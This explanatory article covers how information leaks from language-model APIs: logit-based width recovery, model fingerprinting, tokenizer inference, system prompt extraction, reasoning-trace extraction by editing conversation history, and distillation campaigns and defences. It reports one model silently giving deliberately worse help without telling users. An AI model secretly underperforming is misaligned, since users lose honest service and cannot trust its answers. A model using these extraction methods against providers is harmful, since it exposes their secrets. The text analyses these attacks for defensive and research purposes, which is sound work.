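| Retraining without a record | The new model did not train on that record | Reproduction of the same content from near-copies | A full training run |
| Unlearning | Usually nothing | Reproduction of the text in ordinary use | Possible damage to other abilities |
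| Filtering exact matches | No long exact copies of indexed text, while the filter is running | Near-copies, if the filter also blocks short matches | An index to store and search, and some harmless answers blocked |

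## What do a model's answers reveal about how it is built?

A model calculates its answers from its weights, so someone who collects enough answers can sometimes work out the weights. This is easy for very simple models. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tested this on services from Amazon and BigML that trained models for customers and made predictions with them. They trained models in their own accounts and reconstructed them from the services' answers.

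The Amazon targets used logistic regression, a formula that a bank might use to predict whether a borrower will repay. It multiplies each fact about the borrower by a weight, adds the results and a constant β, and converts the total into a probability *p*. Anyone who sees *p* can undo the last step:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + β

Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. With *n* facts there are *n* + 1 unknowns, so *n* + 1 different queries are usually enough to solve for them. Copying one Amazon model took 650 queries and another took 1,485, and both copies agreed with the originals on every input Tramèr and colleagues tested. BigML's decision trees have no such equation, but the team still copied one in about 35 minutes with 4,013 queries. When models returned only labels, without probabilities, the team could still match many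 of them on over 99% of inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

These methods don't work on large language models. A language model passes its input through many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so its answers don't give simple equations in the weights, as the answers of a logistic regression do. Later attacks on small neural networks got around this by changing the input very slightly and seeing how the output changed, but a language model's input is made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed slightly. Language models are also orders of magnitude larger than any model that researchers have copied this way. The last layer is an exception, because only the softmax comes after it, and that is easy to undo.

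### The width of the last layer

In March 2024, two papers independently showed that token scores reveal the size of this layer: *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024).

Before it scores the possible next tokens, a language model condenses its calculations into a list of *d* numbers, the hidden state *h*. The number *d* is the model's width. The last layer multiplies *h* by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

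*z* = *W* *h*

The result, *z*, is the list of logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The first Llama models had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens but widths *d* of only 4,096 to 8,192. They compute all 32,000 scores from *d* numbers, so the list of scores can vary in only *d* independent directions.

A toy model has two hidden numbers, *a* and *b*, and a vocabulary of five words. Its last layer scores the words using the formulas in the top row.

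| Hidden state (*a*, *b*) | Yes = *a* | No = *b* | Maybe = *a* + *b* | Always = 2*a* − *b* | Never = 2*b* − *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The third list of scores is the sum of the first two. Every other list this model can produce is also a multiple of the first plus a multiple of the second. The model can never give all five words a score of 1, for example, because "Maybe" would then have to score 2. Someone who saw only the scores would find that two independent lists are enough to produce all the others, and would conclude that the model has two hidden numbers.

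If the columns of a matrix *Q* are *n* lists of scores from a real model, and the columns of *H* are the corresponding hidden states, then *Q* = *W* *H*. The rank of *Q* (its number of independent columns) can't exceed the model's width *d*, and in practice it equals *d* once there are enough lists. Because computers round numbers, the extra lists aren't exactly redundant, but they are usually easy to tell apart from independent ones. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models and got within one of the stated width on five. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, they counted 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 directions.

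The scores also reveal the last layer itself, except for the choice of coordinates. In the toy model, an outsider can't tell whether the hidden numbers are *a* and *b* or, say, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* with a different matrix to match. Carlini and colleagues tested five of OpenAI's models with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
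|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. Finlayson and colleagues, who had made no such agreement, published an estimate for a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They counted between 4,600 and 4,650 but guessed that the true width was 4,096, since designers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the count. Based on that width, they suggested that the model might use about 7 billion parameters for each token. I would treat the guess of 4,096 with caution, because the width of babbage-002 isn't a power of two, and neither are two of the four Llama widths.

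The last layer is also a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-parameter Llama, it holds about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. The method can't be extended directly to the layer before it, because a single nonlinear step breaks the method. A competitor who learns the width can estimate a model's size, and perhaps what it costs to run, but can't use the width to build a copy. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences.

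Token probabilities can also reveal the number format a model uses. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred this format from 20 token log probabilities in a single reply. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers for their logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format. A customer could use this test to notice when a provider switches to cheaper, lower-precision arithmetic.

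### What the API changes cost researchers

No major provider returned complete lists of scores, but OpenAI and Google returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens and offered logit bias, a setting that lets a customer make chosen tokens more or less likely. By combining the two features, an attacker could recover the rest of the list. According to the blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted requests that used the two features together, which makes the attack considerably more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not exposed.

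Another defence is to add noise to the scores, but this makes them less useful to everyone. A provider could also limit requests, but an attacker can open several accounts, so the limit would have to work across accounts, and the provider would have to keep a shared record of what its customers ask. A developer could also design a last layer without the bottleneck, but that means training a new model.

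Since then, access to log-probabilities has become inconsistent. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message stating that reasoning models don't support them. With reasoning switched off, only some GPT-5 models returned them. Developers had been using the probabilities to judge how confident a model was in its answer. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one who moved from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini writes that this was no longer possible and asks for another method.

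Researchers lose more when providers withhold token probabilities, since most membership tests and the more sensitive memorisation tests depend on them. Repeated sampling can't replace these probabilities when a passage would appear only once in a billion attempts.

Hiding all probabilities seems excessive if the only aim is to protect the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete scores from an API that doesn't offer logit bias, so a provider could remove that setting and keep returning the top few probabilities. Customers who used it to forbid certain words could have a simple blocklist instead. However, Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings might also leak scores. Probabilities also help competitors train imitations of the model, which gives providers a separate reason to hide them.

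### Scores as a signature

The directions in which a model's scores can vary also identify it. If another toy model scored "Maybe" as *a* − *b*, the first model could not produce most of its lists of scores. Finlayson and colleagues could distinguish even successive saved versions of the same small Pythia model this way.

An auditor can use this to infer what a provider has changed. If a model's scores change while the possible directions stay the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the directions change too, the provider has altered the last layer. An auditor could also catch a company selling access to an open model against its licence, unless the company had fine-tuned the model slightly to avoid detection.

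Anyone who has worked out the directions can invent scores that fit them, so this signature is easy to forge. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes one that is much harder to fake. It depends on a step the toy example left out. Nearly all language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer. With two hidden numbers and a length of 1, *a*² + *b*² = 1, so the hidden states lie on a circle. The last layer stretches and rotates this circle, so the model's scores lie on an ellipse, or with *d* hidden numbers, an ellipse in *d* dimensions. Scores from any other model almost certainly don't lie on this ellipse.

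Checking a list against a known ellipse is quick, but working out an unknown ellipse takes about *d*²/2 complete lists, where *d* is the model's width. The 2025 paper estimates that collecting them at September 2025 prices would cost about $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Working out the ellipse from them then takes time proportional to *d*⁶, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. For the larger model, this would take thousands of years on the researchers' machines. They extrapolated that figure from widths of 256 or less, and nobody has ruled out a faster method.

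Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a provider could give its ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the answer's scores against the ellipse. The third party would have to be very trustworthy, because anyone who has the ellipse can forge scores. A forger without it could combine genuine scores from different answers, and the third party would need another way to detect this. The scheme also requires an API that returns log-probabilities. By late 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered one, for a handful of models.

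### Recognising a model by its words

Auditors can identify a model from text alone, though less rigorously. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Most models favour the same few answers, but each also tends to repeat some less common ones, such as "petrichor" where the others give "lavender". Parikh counted how often each model gave each answer, then used the counts to pick the model most likely to have produced a new set of answers. With forty answers, this method picked the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. A short system prompt reduced accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

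Such tests matter because many companies resell access to models they didn't develop, and can save money by substituting a cheaper one. Parikh spent $7.20 checking 96 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to different providers. In 92 cases, the answers matched the advertised model. One of the other four services was selling Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Another gave answers consistent with the right model running with its reasoning turned off, and two remained unexplained.

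Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", which resell models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer them (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026). They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers. Of the 24 models they tested from three of the services, 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right, while the resold versions got about 37%. The researchers caution that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it, and that poor performance alone doesn't show which model is running.

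An attacker can use the same tests to identify the model behind a product, and then try methods already known to work on that model. A provider can hardly prevent this, because the model's ordinary answers contain the evidence.

### What the tokenizer reveals

The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, contains clues about the training data. Developers often publish it even when they keep the model secret, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate their bills.

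Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. Starting from single bytes, the software repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text into a new token. The published list of merges therefore shows which pair was most common at each step. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break, a pair that is rare in prose but common in code.

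Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned such clues into percentages. Suppose the data contains only English and code. Per thousand pairs, "t" followed by "h" occurs 30 times in English and 5 times in code, while a semicolon followed by a line break occurs 20 times in code and never in English. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, the share of code, α, must satisfy

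20α ≥ 5α + 30(1 − α)

so at least two thirds of the data was code. The actual method combines thousands of these inequalities and finds the mixture that violates them least. In tests on tokenizers with known training data, it was far more accurate than simpler methods.

| Tokenizer | Estimated training data |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99% English |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% code, 3% non-English text |
| GPT-4o | 39% non-English text |
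| Claude 1 and 2 | 58% code, 4% non-English text |

These figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. For the first Llama, Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23% of the tokenizer's data, whereas Meta reported 4.5% for the model's training data. The estimates also become much less accurate when the samples used for comparison differ in style from the original data.

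A competitor can get a rough idea of a developer's mix of training data from the tokenizer's vocabulary, and an auditor can see which languages the developer neglected. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) uses odd Chinese entries in GPT-4o's vocabulary to estimate how much of its Chinese training data was polluted. A developer can prevent this by keeping the tokenizer private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3, but customers then find it harder to check what they are paying for.

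### System prompts

Bills can also show signs of hidden instructions. When Parikh asked for today's date through OpenRouter, the request was billed as 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. Grok's surplus was the same for every message, so either xAI or OpenRouter was adding over a thousand tokens of fixed text. The bill doesn't show what this text contains.

A model will often recite its hidden system prompt when asked. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) found that simple requests recovered hidden prompts from 11 models with high probability. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. On every platform, at least 81% of the applications tested leaked their system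 prompts. Because the true prompts were secret, the researchers asked developers to confirm the text where possible. Otherwise, they required consistent output in at least seven of ten attempts and the agreement of two reviewers. A model could conceivably invent the same text repeatedly, but this is unlikely to explain such high rates.

About 52% of the applications that leaked their prompts had instructions not to reveal them. Yang and colleagues found that as a model begins its answer, its attention shifts from that instruction towards the user's request.

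Every leaked prompt contained enough of the application's logic to help someone clone it, and 1.6% of the leaks also included credentials or other access details. For instance, a popular travel planner had the key to its paid map service in its prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could have run up charges on the developer's account. An auditor can also use a leaked prompt to check whether an application has instructions its users should know about.

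Filters that look for the prompt in the model's answers protect it better than instructions do, but Yang and colleagues found that they also make applications less useful. Another approach is to look for suspicious patterns across a series of requests that seem harmless individually. In controlled tests of the detector from *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, 2026), two adaptive attacks recovered the exact prompt at most 1% of the time and part of it at most 9% of the time. However, a determined attacker might spread the requests over many accounts.

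Developers are safer assuming that the prompt will leak. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. Passwords and keys belong in systems that the model can't read. If a bank limits transfers to $5,000 a day, its payment software should enforce the limit, so that a customer who reads the chatbot's instructions, or talks the chatbot out of following them, still can't transfer more.

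## How are a model's abilities copied by training on its answers?

A competitor can make a working copy of a language model by asking it thousands or millions of questions and training another model on the answers, without knowing the original's weights, width or system prompt. This is called distillation. The original model is called the teacher, and the new one is called the student.

### What the student learns

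The original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. If the teacher gives each possible next token *v* the probability *p*(*v*), and the student gives it *q*(*v*), the student's loss at that position is

loss = −Σᵥ *p*(*v*) × log *q*(*v*)

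The training loss is smallest when the student's probabilities are identical to the teacher's. If the teacher gives "Yes" a probability of 86.7%, "Usually" 11.7% and "No" 1.6%, the student learns from that single position that "Usually" is a reasonable second choice and "No" hardly ever fits.

A developer can do this with its own models, but outsiders usually get only text. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give the loss for this case. If the teacher's answer consists of the tokens *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, then

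loss = −Σₜ log *q*(*r*ₜ | question, *r*₁ … *r*ₜ₋₁)

Training on the teacher's answers uses the same loss as pretraining, with the answers in place of web pages. If the teacher happens to write "Yes", the student learns only that "Yes" was right. Averaged over many answers to the same question, this loss equals the loss computed from the teacher's probabilities, because the teacher writes each token as often as its probabilities dictate. Text therefore contains the same information as the probabilities, but collecting it takes far more queries.

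Distillation has many ordinary uses. Developers routinely distil their large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. In academia, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Some developers now use open-weight models as teachers. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects this to continue and suggests these models may be easier to distil from because researchers can modify them.

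### Why reasoning traces are valuable

Many recent models write a reasoning trace, a series of intermediate steps, before the final answer. For 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add the two to get 408. A student trained on the trace can learn this method directly, instead of having to find one from the answer alone. A long trace also gives the student thousands of tokens to learn from instead of one or two.

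Anthropic has measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software. A student trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of them scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). The article doesn't give the student's score before distillation, so it is unclear how much the summaries helped. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the same pattern in coding and defensive security tasks.

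Early attempts to copy ChatGPT reproduced its confident, well-organised style without most of its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the results were about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had hardly improved on tests of factual knowledge, coding and other skills, except on tasks that their training examples covered well.

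Since then, open models have become much stronger even before distillation, traces have begun to show the student how to solve a problem as well as what a solution looks like, and developers have started to follow distillation with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts problems itself, and training makes its successful attempts more probable. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled data mostly gives the student a starting point, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Beren has some inside knowledge, since his company, Zyphra, also distils other models.

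The two stages can overlap, because a teacher can also write the practice problems for reinforcement learning or grade the student's attempts. Neither use requires the student to imitate the teacher's answers, so the 2023 result doesn't apply to them.

### The campaigns that American companies and agencies describe

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this restriction and have over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

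| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it mainly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

According to Anthropic, the laboratories bought access from proxy services that resell Claude through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

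Anthropic used internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies to attribute the campaigns. The request data in one campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check these attributions because Anthropic described the evidence but didn't publish it.

Other developers have made similar accusations. In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence team described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic both named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in their accusations, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

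In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three laboratories that Anthropic had named. It accuses the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy.

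In the advisory, the agencies call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. But DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run, and left out earlier research and experiments.

The dates are also odd. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but then the period they give is wrong.

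### What the accused have replied

None of the six companies had commented publicly when Stan (2026) reported on the advisory in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The Chinese embassy had called similar White House accusations in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*.

Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

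Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see the dispute as a way for the United States to extend its domestic policy agenda abroad. They point to a State Department cable that told American diplomats worldwide to draw attention to the alleged theft.

Many people outside China were unsympathetic too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion a few months earlier to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The comparison is fair as a comment on Anthropic's conduct, but it is irrelevant to whether the campaigns took place.

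### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

Opinions differ widely on how much distillation has contributed to the progress of Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan described distillation campaigns as serious, but argued that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American researchers recognise.

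DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total that Anthropic reported, but fine-tuning needs far fewer examples than pretraining. The Shanghai team used only 10,750 to train a model with 72 billion parameters. A small set of well-chosen traces can be more useful than millions of routine answers. Anthropic's count also excludes anything DeepSeek collected from other companies' models.

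Evidence from a laboratory that lost access to American models would be more informative. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. This suggests that Z.AI depended on American models to some degree, but the evidence is weak because it comes from that one source, who also expected new American restrictions on computing power to delay the model further.

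That month Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4. The company says a new design makes it as good as models three or four times its size. If so, Z.AI can still make progress by other means.

Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that losing the ability to distill would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies that have their own data. Beren adds that China has plenty of experts who could write training examples, but that getting them from a model is much cheaper. On this view, distillation mainly saves time and money, which could still matter a lot in a field where a few months' lead is valuable. This is compatible with Chan's point that Chinese laboratories also innovate.

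Student models may also have trouble outperforming their teachers. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on whoever makes the next breakthrough.

### Finding the accounts

A single distillation request often looks harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that any business might send, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

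Developers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and repetitive prompts. The September advisory also recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for personal subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company. It urges developers, cloud platforms and resellers to share what they find, because a laboratory can spread its requests over all of them.

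Bans raise the costs of a campaign but don't stop it, since the proxy service can replace a banned account with a new one. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack, 许 reports. The company has also given up what it calls meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens' worth of paid traffic. It has urged its competitors to adopt similar defences, because a developer that does nothing keeps that revenue, and a laboratory can switch to a teacher with weaker protection.

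### Hiding the reasoning

Because reasoning traces are so useful for training, the leading developers now hide them or show only summaries. A customer may still be able to extract the hidden trace. In an API conversation, the customer's software usually resends the earlier messages with each new request, and can edit them first. An attacker can exploit this to get the model to reveal its reasoning from an earlier answer.

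Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted such changes. Newer Anthropic accounts can't edit the conversation history of some recent models, and older Claude models can't read the traces of newer ones. OpenAI's API discards the hidden reasoning if someone has altered an earlier message. Both companies also use classifiers to check the model's output for traces. In OpenAI's internal tests, extraction attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei.

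Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports similar progress in actual use, and estimates that the company's new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. Distillers can still train on final answers and summaries, and Anthropic's experiment shows that training on summaries can produce a capable student. Anthropic also can't count extraction it fails to detect.

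These measures also affect honest customers. According to Anthropic's instructions for developers, they have to change some software, such as programs that shorten a long conversation by rewriting its earlier messages. The classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. But if one request in 1,000 were an extraction attempt, up to half of the requests it blocked could come from honest customers. Anthropic has charged for these blocked requests since 24 September 2026.

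O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them. For instance, when an AI agent is about to delete the wrong files, its trace may be the first warning. Summaries keep some of this benefit, but they can omit the step that would have alarmed the user.

### Altering the answers

The September advisory recommends a more aggressive defence. Developers should "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that training on them is less worthwhile.

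Ma and colleagues tested a version of this in which a second model rewrites each trace before the customer sees it. The rewriting must make a student trained on the new traces much less accurate than one trained on the originals, while hardly lowering the teacher's own accuracy. To find good instructions for the rewriting model, they tried many candidates on sample students and used the results to propose better ones.

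The best instructions reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3% and often slightly improved the teacher's. More capable students lost more accuracy, perhaps because they learned the faulty reasoning more thoroughly. Earlier methods instead changed how the teacher chooses its tokens, which often made its text unnatural and its answers less accurate.

It is uncertain how well this would work against a large laboratory. Ma and colleagues assume that the student learns from a single teacher, whereas the advisory describes companies that collect answers from several. A laboratory could compare the teachers' answers and discard those that disagree or look strange. According to the agencies, the companies already look for countermeasures by checking the quality of what they collect. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that existing methods leave visible signs, and proposes one that changes only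 the sentences that most influence the rest of the trace. But better-hidden alterations are also harder for honest customers to notice.

Stan's objection to the advisory is that a developer can't be certain who is distilling, so some honest customers will get altered answers without knowing it. Under the conditions that Ma and colleagues set, these customers would still get correct final answers. But a student who wanted to learn from the reasoning, or an engineer checking it for mistakes, would get something worse than they had paid for. The advisory's summary of its recommendations doesn't ask developers to keep the answers correct.

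### Switching to a weaker model

Anthropic had already seen customers react badly to silent changes. At its release, Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately worse help with building advanced AI and didn't tell the user. The policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", *Behold Mythos!* reports, and Anthropic soon abandoned the practice.

Fable 5 handled suspected distillation openly from the start, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out. If a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 refuses it or passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a message about the change. An honest customer who gets a weaker answer can then complain or rephrase the request.

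The drawback is that a distiller also learns which requests the classifier recognises. Opus 4.8 is also a good teacher, as Anthropic's experiment with its full traces showed. According to the advisory, Moonshot still extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model. If this is right, the classifiers missed many of Moonshot's requests.

### How a text watermark works

The last defence, watermarking, may help to prove distillation but doesn't stop it. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's answers that readers can't see but the developer can detect with a secret key. If a student model picks up the pattern, the developer has evidence that it was trained on those answers.

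Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", and gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" a probability of 40%. Normally the software uses a random number to choose between them. With a watermark, it uses the secret key and the last few words to calculate a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate. In a scheme that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, it then picks the word with the highest value of

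*r*^(1/*p*)

where *r* is the word's number and *p* is its probability. If "overcast" gets 0.5 and "grey" gets 0.6, their values are about 0.31 and 0.28, so the software picks "overcast". After a different sentence, the numbers would be different and "grey" might win. Over many sentences, each word wins as often as its probability dictates, so the watermark has no visible effect on the text.

Someone with the key can later recalculate *r* for every word that appears in a text. If the key played no part in the choices, these numbers average 0.5. In watermarked text, the average for a word with probability *p* is

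1 / (1 + *p*)

For a choice between two equally likely words, this comes to about 0.67. After ten choices, that average is only 1.8 standard errors above 0.5, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. After a hundred, it is 5.8 standard errors above, and chance is practically ruled out, so detection needs a reasonably long text.

If only one word fits, *p* is close to 1 and the average stays near 0.5. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Code contains fewer free choices than ordinary prose, so its watermark is weaker.

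Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a watermark of this general kind. Its version is based on SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When Google tried that method on part of Gemini's traffic, users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers did not differ significantly.

Anthropic adopted the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act and did not mention distillation as a reason. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required developers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that a very similar Californian law took effect on the same day. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it can't yet reliably limit it to one region.

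Raschka, a machine learning researcher, initially asked why developers couldn't mark text only for EU users. A reader replied that a developer can't know where an answer will end up. Raschka still thinks the rule is too strict, and compares it to holding a drug manufacturer responsible when someone else exports its product to a country that hasn't approved it.

The watermark identifies Claude but not the customer. It also can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Light editing usually leaves the watermark detectable, but rewriting the text with another model can remove it.

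### Finding a teacher's watermark in the student

A watermark in the teacher's text is useful against distillation only if it can still be detected in the student after training. According to Ma and colleagues, most existing detection methods look for shifts in how often the student uses certain tokens. These tests sometimes flag a student that wasn't trained on the teacher's text, so a developer who did copy the teacher can plausibly deny it.

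They propose planting an association in the rewritten traces instead. The developer chooses a trigger and a response that have no natural connection. A student trained on the traces learns to connect the two, and the developer can test for this by asking it a few questions. In their experiments, this reliably identified watermarked students with essentially no false alarms.

A laboratory that knew about the method could search its data for odd associations or have another model reword every trace before training. The developer also has to be able to query the student. This is easy with open-weight models, which many Chinese laboratories release, but impossible if a company uses the student only internally. Claude's ordinary watermark is also weaker here because it is sparse in code, and the campaigns Anthropic described concentrated on coding.

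### What the law allows

No general law prohibits distillation. The most obvious restriction is a company's terms of service. OpenAI's terms limit the use of its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission for this. But a contract is hard to enforce against a foreign company that bought access from a reseller under false names. When Anthropic accused the three laboratories in February, it had not announced any lawsuits against them.

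A developer is unlikely to win a copyright claim that the student model copied its model's answers. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright, which rules out text that a model wrote by itself. OpenAI's terms also give the customer any rights the company has in the answers.

Trade secret law may offer more protection, particularly for hidden reasoning traces, which developers try to keep secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act allows reverse engineering a product to discover a secret, but not using misrepresentation to do so. A laboratory that opened thousands of accounts under false identities would therefore be in a weaker legal position than an ordinary customer who studied the answers. Even so, the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that neither this law nor the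 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is likely to be enough against large, state-affiliated campaigns.

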